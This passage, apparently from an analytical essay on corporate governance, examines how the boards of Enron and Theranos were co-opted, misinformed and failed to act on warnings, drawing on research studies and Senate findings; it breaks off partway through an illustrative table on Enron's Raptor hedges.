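For Theranos the sum is easy, since everyone on the board of October 2015 except Holmes herself had joined under her:

**11 ÷ 12 = 0.92**

This is far above average, but the same would be true of almost any company still run by its founder, including many honest ones. A young company scores high only because no director was there before the founder.

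Enron is a better test of the measure because its directors had joined at different times. Lay became chairman in 1986. Duncan, Jaedicke, LeMaistre and Winokur had all joined the year before, and by 2001 they chaired four of the five committees. If one dates Lay's tenure from 1986 and leaves Lay himself out of the count, at most 10 of the 15 directors were co-opted:

**10 ÷ 15 = 0.67**

That is somewhat above the average of 0.47 but well within the normal range. The result also depends heavily on one date. The four chairmen arrived at about the same time as Lay, and if they are counted as his people, the figure could be as high as 14 ÷ 15, or 0.93, about the same as at Theranos.

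Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is a badly misleading measure of Enron's board in 2001. Lay handed the job of chief executive to Jeffrey Skilling in February and took it back in August. Nearly all the directors had joined before February, so a researcher who applied the formula mechanically would have put Enron's co-option at or near zero in the year it went bankrupt. But Lay had remained chairman throughout, and the directors were no less loyal to him than before.

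Coles and colleagues also tried a version that gives more weight to longer-serving directors, reasoning that a co-opted director becomes more influential, and perhaps more loyal, over time. They quote the governance expert Nell Minow, who said that directors find it harder to press the chief executive for answers the longer they have been on a board. That is plausible, but it applies just as much to directors who joined before the chief executive took office. In the weighted version, each extra year that Duncan or Jaedicke spent working with Lay makes Enron's board look less co-opted, even though their 16 years with him probably made them trust him more.

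Anyone who had used co-option to find boards like Enron's would probably have missed Enron, although a statistical measure that is wrong about one company can still be right about thousands of others. Jaedicke would have caused no concern on any of the usual criteria, because he was an accounting professor with no listed financial tie and had joined the board before Lay became chairman.

### Friends and appointees

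Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied whether Fortune 100 directors with no financial or family tie to the chief executive had social ties to him, such as a shared university, military service, home region or acquaintance. By the conventional test, 87 percent of the boards were independent, but only 62 percent were when social ties were also counted. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less, and the executives' pay and dismissal depended more on company performance.

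Shared background is an imperfect measure of friendship. Shultz and Holmes had led very different lives but saw each other often. Several of Enron's directors had close personal relationships with Lay, and some of these may have developed after they joined the board, which a comparison of universities and home towns would not reveal.

Chief executives seem to bring in people they know. *External Networking* found that companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to add directors who already had ties to the chief executive. Like the link between friendship and pay, this shows that boards with such directors are more comfortable for the chief executive, but not that they are more likely to overlook fraud.

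*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2015) measured what share of a company's top executives and directors had been appointed during the chief executive's tenure. Where that share was higher, the company was more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught if it did. Chief executives with more such appointees were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fraud came to light. Khanna, Kim and Lu suggest that these appointees make fraud easier to organise, because it usually takes several people.

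Dishonest chief executives may appoint more allies, in which case the appointments would be a symptom of the fraud and not its cause. To test this, the study looked at deaths of directors and executives, which give the chief executive a vacancy to fill whether or not he is planning a fraud. If companies with such vacancies then have more fraud, the appointments themselves are probably responsible. The link between appointments and fraud held in this test, and also in one based on deaths of chief executives, whose successors start with few appointees of their own.

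Deaths are a clever but imperfect source of evidence, since losing a senior colleague can disrupt a company's controls in other ways. Researchers who study fraud also can't observe the frauds that were never discovered, so they have to estimate separately how often companies cheat and how often cheats are caught. Their estimates depend partly on their statistical assumptions.

Khanna and colleagues also examined ties from earlier jobs, education and social organisations. These ties mostly had no significant relation to whether a fraud was detected or whether the chief executive kept his job afterwards. This does not contradict Hwang and Kim, who studied pay and dismissals in general, but it suggests that for fraud, who appointed a director matters more than these ties.

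*Corporate fraud and external social connectedness of independent directors* (2017) found that companies whose independent directors had more connections outside the company were no more likely to commit fraud, but were less likely to be caught. An increase of one standard deviation in those connections was associated with a 22.5 percent lower likelihood of detection. Perhaps outsiders are slower to suspect a company with respected directors. That would fit Theranos, whose directors were very well connected, though the study did not cover companies like it.

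### The American rules after Enron

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and required them to set up a way for employees to report concerns about the accounts. It barred committee members from accepting any consulting fee from the company, and required the company to disclose whether the committee included a financial expert. The act also banned most company loans to directors and executives, and limited the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit.

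The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then tightened their rules, which the SEC approved in November 2003. Most listed companies now need a majority of independent directors, and independent directors must control nominations and executive pay. They must also meet regularly without management, which Enron's outside directors had not routinely done. Companies in which one holder has more than half the votes are exempt from several of these requirements, so Theranos could have avoided some of them even if it had been listed.

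Before the reform, the New York Stock Exchange let a paid consultant sit on the audit committee if the board decided that the payments did not affect his judgement, which is how Wakeham could serve. Under the new rules, a director was not independent if he had received more than $100,000 (later raised to $120,000) from the company in any of the previous three years, apart from his board pay. He was also not independent if he worked for another business whose dealings with the company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2 percent of that business's revenue.

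These rules would have changed little on Enron's board. Urquhart would have failed the independence test. Wakeham would have had to leave the audit committee or give up his fees, but $72,000 was below the general limit, so he could have kept chairing the nominating committee. Winokur would have passed, because the rule on suppliers covers their employees but not their outside directors. The New York exchange does not automatically disqualify directors whose institutions receive donations, so LeMaistre, Mendelsohn and Gramm would also have passed unless the board had decided that the gifts compromised them. Belfer might have failed, depending on how much money Enron and his company paid each other. Even without him, 12 of the 15 directors would have counted as independent.

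Banning consulting fees for audit committee members and requiring outside directors to meet alone would still have been improvements. Separate meetings would have let Enron's outside directors discuss Lay and Skilling without them in the room. But the rules would not have removed Duncan, Jaedicke, LeMaistre or Winokur, who chaired the committees that supervised Enron's finances, accounts and pay.

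Companies also found ways to comply while keeping friendly boards. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had ties to management. *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (Kim and Lu, 2016) found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives, through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen at companies that had added independent directors with social ties to the chief executive, which suggests that ties to executives and ties to directors could substitute for each other.

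The new majority rule also had the side effect of increasing co-option. Companies without enough independent directors had to appoint some quickly, and all of these newcomers arrived under the current chief executive. Coles and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, because the increase came from the rule rather than from the chief executive becoming more powerful. The effect on pay was still clear. The effect on dismissals pointed the same way but was only weakly significant, and the evidence that co-opted boards let chief executives invest more became too weak to rely on. So the study gives fairly good evidence that co-option raises pay, and weaker evidence that it protects chief executives who perform badly.

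### Does independence reduce misconduct?

The best-known early evidence that outside directors help prevent fraud comes from Mark Beasley (1996), who compared 75 American companies that had committed financial-statement fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. The companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors, but having an audit committee made no significant difference.

In a 2005 paper, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha matched each of 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry. The likelihood of a correction was not related to the independence of the board or the audit committee. But corrections were much rarer at companies where an independent director on the board or audit committee had a background in accounting or finance.

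The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Beasley counted frauds, while the other study looked at corrected accounts, many of which contain honest mistakes. The companies Beasley studied were also from the 1980s and early 1990s, when many boards still consisted largely of insiders. Adding several outsiders to a board that has none may help a lot, while raising the share of independent directors from 70 to 90 percent may hardly help at all. Enron's board already had so many independent directors that a few more would not have made a difference.

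Neither study shows cause and effect. A chief executive who intends to cheat has good reason to avoid outside directors, so fraudulent companies might have fewer of them even if outsiders never caught anyone. Well-run companies may also be more likely to recruit independent directors and to keep honest accounts. Matching companies by size and industry does not solve this, because their executives may still differ in honesty.

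There is somewhat better evidence for an independent audit committee than for an independent board. In Khanna and colleagues' study, an independent audit committee was the only standard form of monitoring that counteracted the effect of a chief executive's appointees on fraud. Enron's audit committee met the standards of its time, but half its members had financial ties to the company. One was a paid consultant, and two worked for organizations that had received Enron donations. Perhaps a committee with no such ties would have done better. But Jaedicke and Wakeham gave Enron the financial expertise that Agrawal and Chadha found helpful, and the company still failed.

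Studies of co-opted boards have found both harms and benefits. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, report that such boards adopt more takeover defences, which protect managers from investors who might buy the company and replace them. They also report that co-opted directors arrange higher pay for managers and that the company's performance suffers. However, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that companies with more co-opted directors were more innovative, mainly because of the co-opted directors who were independent. A chief executive who is unlikely to be fired over one bad year is freer to try things that might fail.

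The same security helps both an honest inventor and a fraud. Theranos's directors thought Holmes was an honest inventor, and if they had been right, patience with her would have been sensible. To find out, they needed reliable information about the blood-testing machine. Independent directors with no ties to Holmes would have needed the same information, and would have had to get it from the company she ran.

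## How executives controlled what directors knew

Directors who give a company ten or twenty days a year learn about it mostly from the people who run it. At Enron, the committee chairmen settled their agendas with management by telephone before each meeting. Management sent the briefing papers and gave most of the presentations, usually with Lay and Skilling in the room. Between meetings, the directors hardly spoke to one another or to anyone at the company. Enron had more than 20,000 employees, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers.

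Enron's directors received plenty of material, but executives decided what it included. A reassuring report is much weaker evidence when management has selected it than when it was drawn at random.

### What a hand-picked report is worth

Suppose one company in ten has serious hidden trouble. A test for it, such as a laboratory inspection, catches 80 percent of the troubled companies and gives a false alarm at 5 percent of the sound ones. These figures are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

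Of 1,000 such companies, 100 are in trouble and 900 are sound. If each company runs the test once and reports whatever comes out, 20 of the troubled companies and 855 of the sound ones get a clean result. For a director who sees a clean result, the chance that his company is in trouble is therefore:

**20 ÷ (20 + 855) = 0.023**

The clean result has cut the risk from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent, so it was well worth having.

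Now suppose that management runs the test ten times and shows the board one clean result if it has any. A troubled company fails to produce one only if all ten tests catch the trouble, and the chance of that is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 percent. So 89 of the 100 troubled companies can show their directors a clean result, and so can practically all of the 900 sound ones:

**89 ÷ (89 + 900) = 0.090**

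The director sees the same document as before, and nothing in it is false, but the risk has fallen only from 10 percent to about 9.

| Tests management can choose from | Chance of trouble after the board sees a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 9.0% |

The calculation assumes that management always runs all the tests and shows the director a clean result whenever it has one. It also assumes that the tests are independent. If they tend to miss the same things, extra tests give management fewer chances to find a clean result, and the risk with ten tests is between 2.3 and 9 percent. Finally, the calculation assumes that the director knows about the other nine tests. If he thinks the test he sees is the only one, he will believe the risk is 2.3 percent when it is about 9 percent.

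If executives choose which of ten test results the board sees, a director can correct for this without technical knowledge by asking for all ten. A troubled company would average eight alarms across the ten tests and a sound one about 0.5, so the director would seldom confuse them. The director could also pick at random which result to see. Few boards face ten versions of the same test, but executives make similar choices all the time, such as which division presents its results, which laboratory the directors tour and which employees they meet.

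### Why executives tell strict boards less

Honest executives also withhold information from directors. Adams and Ferreira (2007) explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors what he knows, they can give him better advice, but they can also monitor him more closely. He has more to fear from sharing information with a more independent board.

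A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a strict board can leave shareholders worse off. Suppose the chief executive gains 3 from good advice and loses 10 if the board overrules him. If fully informed, a strict board would overrule him half the time and a friendly board a fifth of the time. By being open with the strict board, he would gain 3 but lose 5 on average, so he tells it as little as he can. By being open with the friendly board, he gains 3 and loses only 2 on average, so he talks. The friendly board then stops a fifth of his plans, while the strict board may stop none because it never hears what is wrong with them.

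Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management. They also compare single boards with two-board systems like Germany's. The chief executive's dilemma arises because the people who advise him can also dismiss him, so he could be franker if separate bodies advised and monitored him. In practice, German supervisory boards do some of both, so the dilemma remains.

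The argument that a friendly board hears more may hold for an honest executive's doubts, but it works much less well for fraud. If exposure means prison, the harm to the chief executive from being overruled is perhaps 100 instead of 10. Telling even the friendly board would then do him an average harm of 20, far more than any advice is worth, so he tells neither board. Theranos's directors were about as friendly as directors get, and Holmes still hid from them which machines ran the blood tests.

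CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a later model in which a board learns either by talking to the chief executive or by gathering its own information, such as by reading through binders of detailed data before a meeting. An aggressive board that does its own research loses less when the chief executive stops sharing information. But if management compiles the binders, the directors are still relying on information that management selected.

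### Where outside directors help and where they do harm

Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, considers two explanations for why studies had found so little link between independent boards and company performance. Directors who qualify as independent under the rules may be less independent in practice, as Hwang and Kim's work on social ties indicates. Or independent directors may help at some companies but not others, because some companies are much harder for an outsider to understand.

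Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas tested the second explanation in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010). Like Coles and colleagues, they used the natural experiment created by rules that forced some companies to add outside directors after Enron's collapse. They compared these companies with ones that already complied.

The figures from Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas are in a 2007 draft that covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36 percent of the companies did not yet meet the coming rules. They estimated that a company was harder for outsiders to understand if few stock analysts forecast its profits, if the forecasts missed by a lot or if the analysts disagreed widely.

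The table shows what happened when the share of outside directors rose by one standard deviation. Return on assets is profit relative to what the company owns, and Tobin's Q is roughly the company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

| Cost of information for outsiders | Change in return on assets | Change in Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 percentage points higher | 11% higher |
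| High | 2.2 percentage points lower | 17.8% lower |

The two effects cancelled out across all companies, which may be why earlier studies found no overall effect. The 2010 article reports the same pattern. It also found that companies seem to know this, and choose fewer outside directors when information is hard to obtain.

The effects are large, and the research design is better than in most studies of boards. However, the study measured performance, not whether directors caught fraud, and its measure of information could be badly wrong for a dishonest company. If a company manipulates its profits to meet forecasts, the forecasts will be accurate and the company will look easy to understand. Enron smoothed its earnings to please the credit-rating agencies, and many analysts followed it, so it would probably have counted as a company where outside directors do well.

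The difficulty of getting information isn't fixed either. Armstrong, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, found signs that companies can change how transparent they are to suit a particular board's need for information. This seems to conflict with Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a stricter board is told less. Both could be right, since a company may publish more for investors while its chief executive tells the directors less.

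### What Theranos showed its directors

Theranos was extremely hard for outsiders to understand because no stock analysts covered it, it published very little data and it treated its methods as secret. The criminal trials and the SEC's lawsuit were mostly about what Holmes told investors and patients, so the public record of what her directors saw is patchy, but the directors who testified agree on the main point.

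Mattis told the jury at Holmes's trial in September 2021 that he had believed Theranos ran its tests on its own analyser, and that he would have wanted to know it was using other manufacturers' machines. He said he eventually no longer knew what to believe about the company. In depositions four years earlier, Shultz and Roughead had also said they believed the tests ran on Theranos's own analyser. According to the SEC's complaint, that analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered.

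Theranos's directors would not have learned the truth by watching a demonstration of the device. The SEC described demonstrations for potential investors in which staff pricked a visitor's finger and appeared to test the blood on the company's machine, but sometimes ran the tests on commercial machines out of sight. According to Wilson, who draws on reporting by the journalists John Carreyrou and Rebecca Jarvis, Holmes was faking results as early as November 2006, in a demonstration to a multinational drug company. The finance chief objected strongly when he found out, and Holmes fired him. No director seems to have asked why he left.

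A faked demonstration gives directors even less information than a hand-picked report. If the demonstration always succeeds, whether or not the device works, a director who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the device was broken should still think so afterwards.

Theranos also showed different laboratories to different visitors. It kept its own devices in one and proven commercial analysers in another. Wilson writes that state inspectors saw only the laboratory with the commercial analysers. Investors, meanwhile, came away believing in Theranos's new device. A director who wanted to check would have had to know that there were two laboratories and ask to see both.

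Holmes also never told the board that she and Balwani were a couple and lived together. The directors approved him as president although he had no experience in blood testing.

Holmes testified in November 2021 that Theranos had altered commercial machines to work with small samples, and had treated the alterations as a trade secret because the large manufacturers could have copied them. That justified withholding the information from competitors, and perhaps from a retail partner, but not from directors, who have a duty to keep the company's secrets. Theranos was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets every director inspect a company's books and records for purposes related to the director's job. Any of the ten outside directors could have demanded a list of which tests ran on which machine.

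### Tyler Shultz's warning

Tyler Shultz told his grandfather George, a Theranos director, about problems with the company's devices without being asked. Tyler had studied biology at Stanford and worked with the devices after joining Theranos in 2013. He saw them give very different results when staff repeated a test on the same blood, and saw colleagues discard results that did not fit.

One of his examples resembles the ten tests described above. In *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou reports that staff ran the syphilis test on samples they knew were positive. The devices detected 65 percent of these in one run and 80 percent in another, but the company's report on the test gave the figure as 95 percent.

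Tyler emailed his concerns to Holmes in early 2014. Balwani sent a contemptuous reply, and Tyler resigned in April. Holmes called his grandfather, George, the same day. Tyler told George what he had seen. By Tyler's account, George answered that the company had failed to convince him that Tyler was stupid, but had convinced him that Tyler was wrong. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory and resigned at about the same time, then came to dinner at George's house and described similar problems. George advised them both to move on.

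George Shultz stayed on the board. A year later, when Theranos suspected his grandson Tyler of talking to the *Wall Street Journal*, two lawyers from David Boies's firm confronted Tyler with legal papers at Shultz's house. Shultz later said publicly that he was proud of how Tyler had handled the situation.

Shultz had heard from two people who had worked with the devices, one of them a close relative with no obvious reason to lie, but he believed Holmes. He had met her almost every week for years, and she had told him about partners, contracts and drug companies that seemed to confirm her story. By comparison, a few months of laboratory work by someone in his early twenties may have seemed weak evidence. But nearly all the evidence for Holmes's story came from Holmes herself, so he was mostly hearing one source repeatedly.

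### Sherron Watkins's letter

At Enron, an equally good warning never reached the outside directors intact. Skilling resigned in August 2001, and the next day Sherron Watkins, a vice president, wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous" that Enron would implode in accounting scandals. She singled out the Raptors, a set of entities that Enron used to keep investment losses out of its reported profits. She wrote that many accountants had approved this treatment, but that their approval would not protect Enron if the deals became public. Watkins sent the letter unsigned at first, but met Lay in person a week later.

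Enron's outside directors heard about Sherron Watkins's letter warning of accounting problems at a meeting on 8 October 2001, almost eight weeks after she wrote it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed that meeting from interviews with the directors.

| What Watkins told Lay | What the outside directors remembered hearing |
|---|---|
| Her name, once she had met him | The complaint came from an anonymous employee |
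| The Raptors' accounting could cause a scandal | The complaint concerned dealings with the partnerships that Fastow had set up |
| Enron would have to hand over its own shares when the deals ended | Nothing about this |
| Investors could not understand the published footnotes | The company's lawyers had found nothing that needed further investigation |

Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, gave most of the presentation. It had advised on some of the transactions that Watkins complained about. A later inquiry for the board, led by William Powers, found that the firm had also agreed with Enron not to second-guess the auditor's accounting. The firm therefore could not have judged her central claim. Lay took part in the discussions in both the audit committee and the full board, and apparently did not correct the presentation.

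At the same meeting, executives announced that Enron would end the Raptors and take a loss of about $800 million. They did not mention that shareholders' equity would also fall by $1.2 billion. Most directors learned of that from the *Wall Street Journal* after Lay had disclosed it to analysts. The board also heard about an employee's complaint that day, but not that it was about the transactions that had caused the loss. Most directors left thinking that the company was still on track, less than two months before it filed for bankruptcy.

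Still, no director asked who the employee was or, it seems, insisted on seeing the letter. The interviewed directors said they read it only after Enron had begun to collapse. They could easily have asked for it, and Lay could hardly have refused. By October it was probably too late to save Enron, but a director who had read the letter in August would have had two more months to find out how bad things were.

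At the Senate Subcommittee's hearing in May 2002, two Enron directors blamed the people who had reported to them. John Duncan testified that more questions would not have prevented the collapse, and Norman Blake said that management and outside experts had failed to give the board complete information, as CNNfn reported. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, replied that the board had given up its role as questioner. The letter supports both sides, since executives filtered it and the directors did nothing to get past the filter.

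### What employees could have told the directors

Enron's directors could have learned a good deal quickly by speaking to more of its staff. Watkins was willing to talk, and Jordan Mintz, an in-house lawyer, probably was too. In March 2001 Mintz sent two senior officers a memo criticising the way Enron approved its deals with Fastow's partnerships. He also tried several times, without success, to get Skilling's signature on these deals, which the directors assumed Skilling was reviewing. Even Fastow admitted to earning $45 million from the partnerships when two directors finally telephoned to ask him in October 2001.

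Two senior Theranos employees had reached the board before Tyler Shultz did. In March 2008, they brought the chairman evidence that Holmes had misled the directors about the technology and the revenue projections. This evidence led the directors to decide to replace her, but she talked them out of it. Less than two weeks later she fired both employees, and according to Wilson, no director looked into the firings.

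In both 2008 and 2014, a director learned the truth from employees and let Holmes respond to what they said. Access to employees helps only if someone other than the accused executive checks their claims. It also helps if the director monitors how those employees are treated afterwards, because their colleagues will watch this before deciding whether to speak.

Boards have some good reasons not to speak to employees without going through the chief executive. Employees who complain can be mistaken or bear a grudge, and managers cannot do their jobs if directors second-guess them in conversations with staff. Staff may also tell a visiting director only what they think management wants the director to hear. A board can reduce these problems by making such conversations routine, so that a visit to the laboratory does not look like an accusation, and by letting directors choose whom they meet.

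Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware law has required directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal and regulatory problems to their attention, and then to monitor it. Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over this duty, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) a Delaware court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for management to report on it. Wilson argues that Theranos's board similarly had no system for learning whether the laboratory followed the rules. When federal inspectors made a surprise visit in September 2015, they found unqualified staff handling samples, expired chemicals and blood stored at the wrong temperature. Theranos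 later had to void almost a million test results.

George Shultz could have checked his grandson Tyler's story without such a system or any knowledge of chemistry. He could have asked Theranos for the results of every run of the syphilis test and compared them with the 95 percent in its report. Tyler had worked on those tests and could have told him which files to request.

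## What Enron's directors were told and approved

Enron's executives hid a good deal from the board, but the directors also approved much of what later ruined the company after executives and auditors had explained it to them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the board knowingly allowed high-risk accounting, a severe conflict of interest in the finance department, and billions of dollars of off-the-books dealings.

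### A board that understood finance

Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor, chaired Enron's audit committee. Its members included Lord Wakeham, a chartered accountant who chaired another company's audit committee. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, had two advanced degrees from Harvard and long experience as an investor. The Subcommittee's staff thought only one audit committee member, the cancer specialist John Mendelsohn, had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

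These directors had little time to use their knowledge. The audit committee met four or five times a year, usually for one or two hours, so it had about four to ten hours a year for Enron's accounts. Enron's annual filings, which the directors signed, listed almost 3,000 related entities, about 600 of them at the same post office box in the Cayman Islands.

### The briefing of 7 February 1999

The audit committee met for about 90 minutes in London on 7 February 1999, at the start of a company trip to see Enron's operations in England and India. All the committee's members attended, along with Lay, Skilling and four partners from the auditor, Arthur Andersen.

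Andersen gave the members a one-page summary of four areas of Enron's accounting, including its "highly structured transactions". It rated each area high, medium or low on three kinds of risk: accounting judgements, disclosure judgements and changes in the rules. Every area had at least one high rating. Andersen's lawyers later said Andersen had meant the page as a warning that others might decide Enron's accounting broke the rules, even though Andersen had approved it. In the most complicated deals, one faulty part could make the accounting for the whole structure wrong.

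David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, spoke from a longer version that listed nine practices, which the directors did not receive. He had written on it, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits", and noted a high risk that others would take a different view. His colleague Thomas Bauer said through a lawyer in 2002 that the partners had told the committee this aloud and had described some practices as "at the edge". Jaedicke testified that he did not recall hearing that any practice pushed limits.

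Bauer's account is not neutral, because Andersen was facing a criminal trial and had an interest in showing that it had warned Enron. But the page of high ratings does not depend on anyone's memory. Andersen also gave the committee similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. No director objected, asked for a second opinion or demanded more cautious accounting.

Andersen called the practices risky but approved them and recommended no change, so a director could reasonably have felt reassured. However, an accounting professor could have asked how much of Enron's profit depended on these judgements, and how much would be left if someone overruled Andersen. Jaedicke told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that when his committee asked Andersen about the transactions, even without management in the room, Andersen usually said it was comfortable with them.

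### Three approvals for Fastow's partnerships

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that traded with the company, unless the chief executive found that this would not harm Enron. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, wanted to run private investment partnerships, known as LJM, that would trade mainly with Enron.

This was a severe conflict of interest. If LJM bought a power plant from Enron for $10 million less than it was worth, Enron's shareholders would lose $10 million and LJM's investors, including Fastow, would gain it. As finance chief, Fastow was supposed to get Enron the best price, and he knew better than any outside buyer how low a price Enron would accept.

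Lay could have approved the arrangement alone, but he asked the board to ratify it, apparently because Andersen insisted. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, an accounting specialist at Andersen, wrote to David Duncan that the idea was terrible from a business point of view, and asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. Duncan agreed that it was a bad idea and replied that Andersen would accept it only with the board's approval. The directors later said they had taken comfort from Andersen's acceptance, so the auditor and the board had each treated the other's consent as a safeguard.

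The board approved the first partnership, LJM1, in a one-hour telephone meeting on 28 June 1999. Management had faxed the proposal to the directors three days earlier and skipped the usual review by the finance committee. In the same meeting the directors dealt with a stock split, an employee share plan, a new corporate jet, a Middle Eastern power plant and a reorganisation, which left an average of ten minutes for each of the six items.

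LJM1's first deal concerned Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought shares in it for $10 million, and they were now worth about $300 million. Enron had already counted the gain as profit, so it would have to report a loss if the shares fell. Management said LJM1 would protect Enron against such a loss "at no cost to Enron" and would also pay it $50 million. Insurers don't normally cover a volatile investment for free and pay the customer as well, so the directors had good reason to ask where the money would come from. Most of it would come from Enron's own stock, which Enron gave LJM1 as part of the deal.

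Some directors later said they had been reassured by an outside accounting firm's opinion that the deal was fair. PricewaterhouseCoopers delivered that opinion on 17 August, seven weeks after the vote. Winokur testified that management had told the board in June to expect the opinion, but the Subcommittee found no mention of it in the presentation.

The board gave the second partnership, LJM2, more attention. The finance committee discussed it in a 90-minute meeting on 11 October 1999, and the full board approved it the next day. One day later the bank Merrill Lynch released a memorandum offering LJM2 to investors, so Fastow had evidently not expected the board to refuse. The memorandum named two of his subordinates, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, as fellow principals, though neither had permission to take part. It also advertised the officers' inside access to Enron as a reason to invest.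 No director remembered asking to see the memorandum. Robert Belfer, a member of the finance committee, received a copy in the mail as a possible investor and threw it away unread.

In October 2000 the board approved a third partnership, LJM3, with even less debate, though it never became active. Winokur argued that the board had applied the code of conduct rather than waived it, since the code allowed exceptions. But management's presentations for all three partnerships explicitly asked for a waiver.

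Robert Campbell, the former head of Sunoco, told the Subcommittee's staff that he would have voted against such a proposal and resigned the next day if the board had passed it. Most of the Enron directors still defended the decision in 2002 and said they would support a similar arrangement at another company if it had proper controls.

### The controls on Fastow's conflict of interest

Enron's directors understood that Fastow had a conflict of interest, and relied on controls to contain it. The presentation for LJM1 included no controls. Management and the board added controls as the partnerships grew, but none of them worked properly.

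| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, review every deal | Both checked narrow points of procedure or risk, and neither checked whether the deal was fair to Enron overall |
| Skilling reviews every deal (from October 2000) | He testified that he did not know of any such duty |
| Staff complete two approval forms before each deal | Some deals had no forms, some forms lacked signatures, and some deals closed before the paperwork was ready |
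| Enron and LJM bargain as independent parties | In at least 13 deals, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow |
| LJM's outside investors can remove Fastow | They needed large majorities in two separate votes |
| The audit committee reviews all deals once a year | It held two reviews of 15 to 30 minutes each |
| The finance committee reviews all deals every quarter (from October 2000) | It held one review, in February 2001 |
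| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's income from LJM (ordered in October 2000) | It never obtained the figure |

In February 2000 the audit committee reviewed a single sheet that listed eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer. A year later it reviewed 12 deals from a two-page list, with at most two and a half minutes for each. The approval forms were usually only a few pages long and would have shown the deals' terms, but no member asked to see one.

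The quarterly reviews stopped after the first. When management sent no report for the May 2001 meeting, Winokur assumed there had been no deals. In August he learned that Fastow had sold his interest in LJM, and he concluded that the conflict was over. The buyer was Kopper, Fastow's former subordinate, but no director asked who had bought it.

Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's head of pay for the outside income of all the top executives. He avoided naming Fastow so as not to start gossip. He never got the information and let the matter drop for a year. When he and John Duncan telephoned Fastow in October 2001, Fastow said he had invested about $5 million to earn his $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

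The directors could have become suspicious much earlier. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that he spent about three hours a week on LJM, and management reported at the same meeting that LJM2 had produced $2 billion in cash flow for Enron in six months. That is more than $25 million for every hour Fastow claimed to have worked, although others also worked on the deals. Nobody asked how LJM2 had done this so quickly.

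*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's board commissioned, examined seven assets that Enron sold to the LJM partnerships near the end of two quarters in 1999. Enron bought back five of them after the quarter had closed, and LJM made a profit every time, even when an asset seemed to have lost value. LJM therefore seems not to have taken the risk of a falling price, as a genuine buyer would, and the sales may have served mainly to improve Enron's quarter-end accounts.

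### How the Raptors worked

In May 2000 management presented the finance committee with the first of the Raptors, the deals that did the most damage to Enron's accounts. Enron held large investments, many of them in technology companies, and had to report a loss when their value fell. A company can protect itself against such losses with a hedge, a contract in which an outsider agrees to cover them for a fee.

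Enron made these contracts with special purpose entities, which are separate legal entities that a company sets up for a particular transaction. Accounting rules at the time let Enron treat such an entity as an outsider if an independent owner controlled it, put in at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and kept that investment at risk.

Fastow's LJM2 put $30 million into each of the four Raptors as the independent owner. Enron contributed its own stock, or contracts to deliver it, to three of them. The fourth relied on rights to buy shares in an affiliate, the New Power Company. Each Raptor agreed to pay LJM2 about $40 million within six months, which would return its $30 million plus a profit of about $10 million. All four made this payment, giving LJM2 a total profit of about $40 million. LJM2 then had none of its original money at risk, and the entities were left with mainly a claim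 on Enron's own stock.

The committee's presentation was five pages long and listed three risks: accounting scrutiny, a substantial fall in Enron's share price, and the Raptor's ability to pay. The company secretary wrote on it, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." This meant Enron would still bear any losses on its investments, but they would not show up in its reported profit.

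A simplified example with invented figures shows how this worked and why it failed. Suppose a Raptor owns only a claim on 5 million Enron shares and has promised to cover any losses on Enron's technology investments.

| Enron share price | Value of the Raptor's claim | Loss on the investments | Loss the Raptor can cover | Loss it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $400 million | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
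| $60 | $300 million | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $40 | $200 million | $250 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| $20 | $100 million | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |

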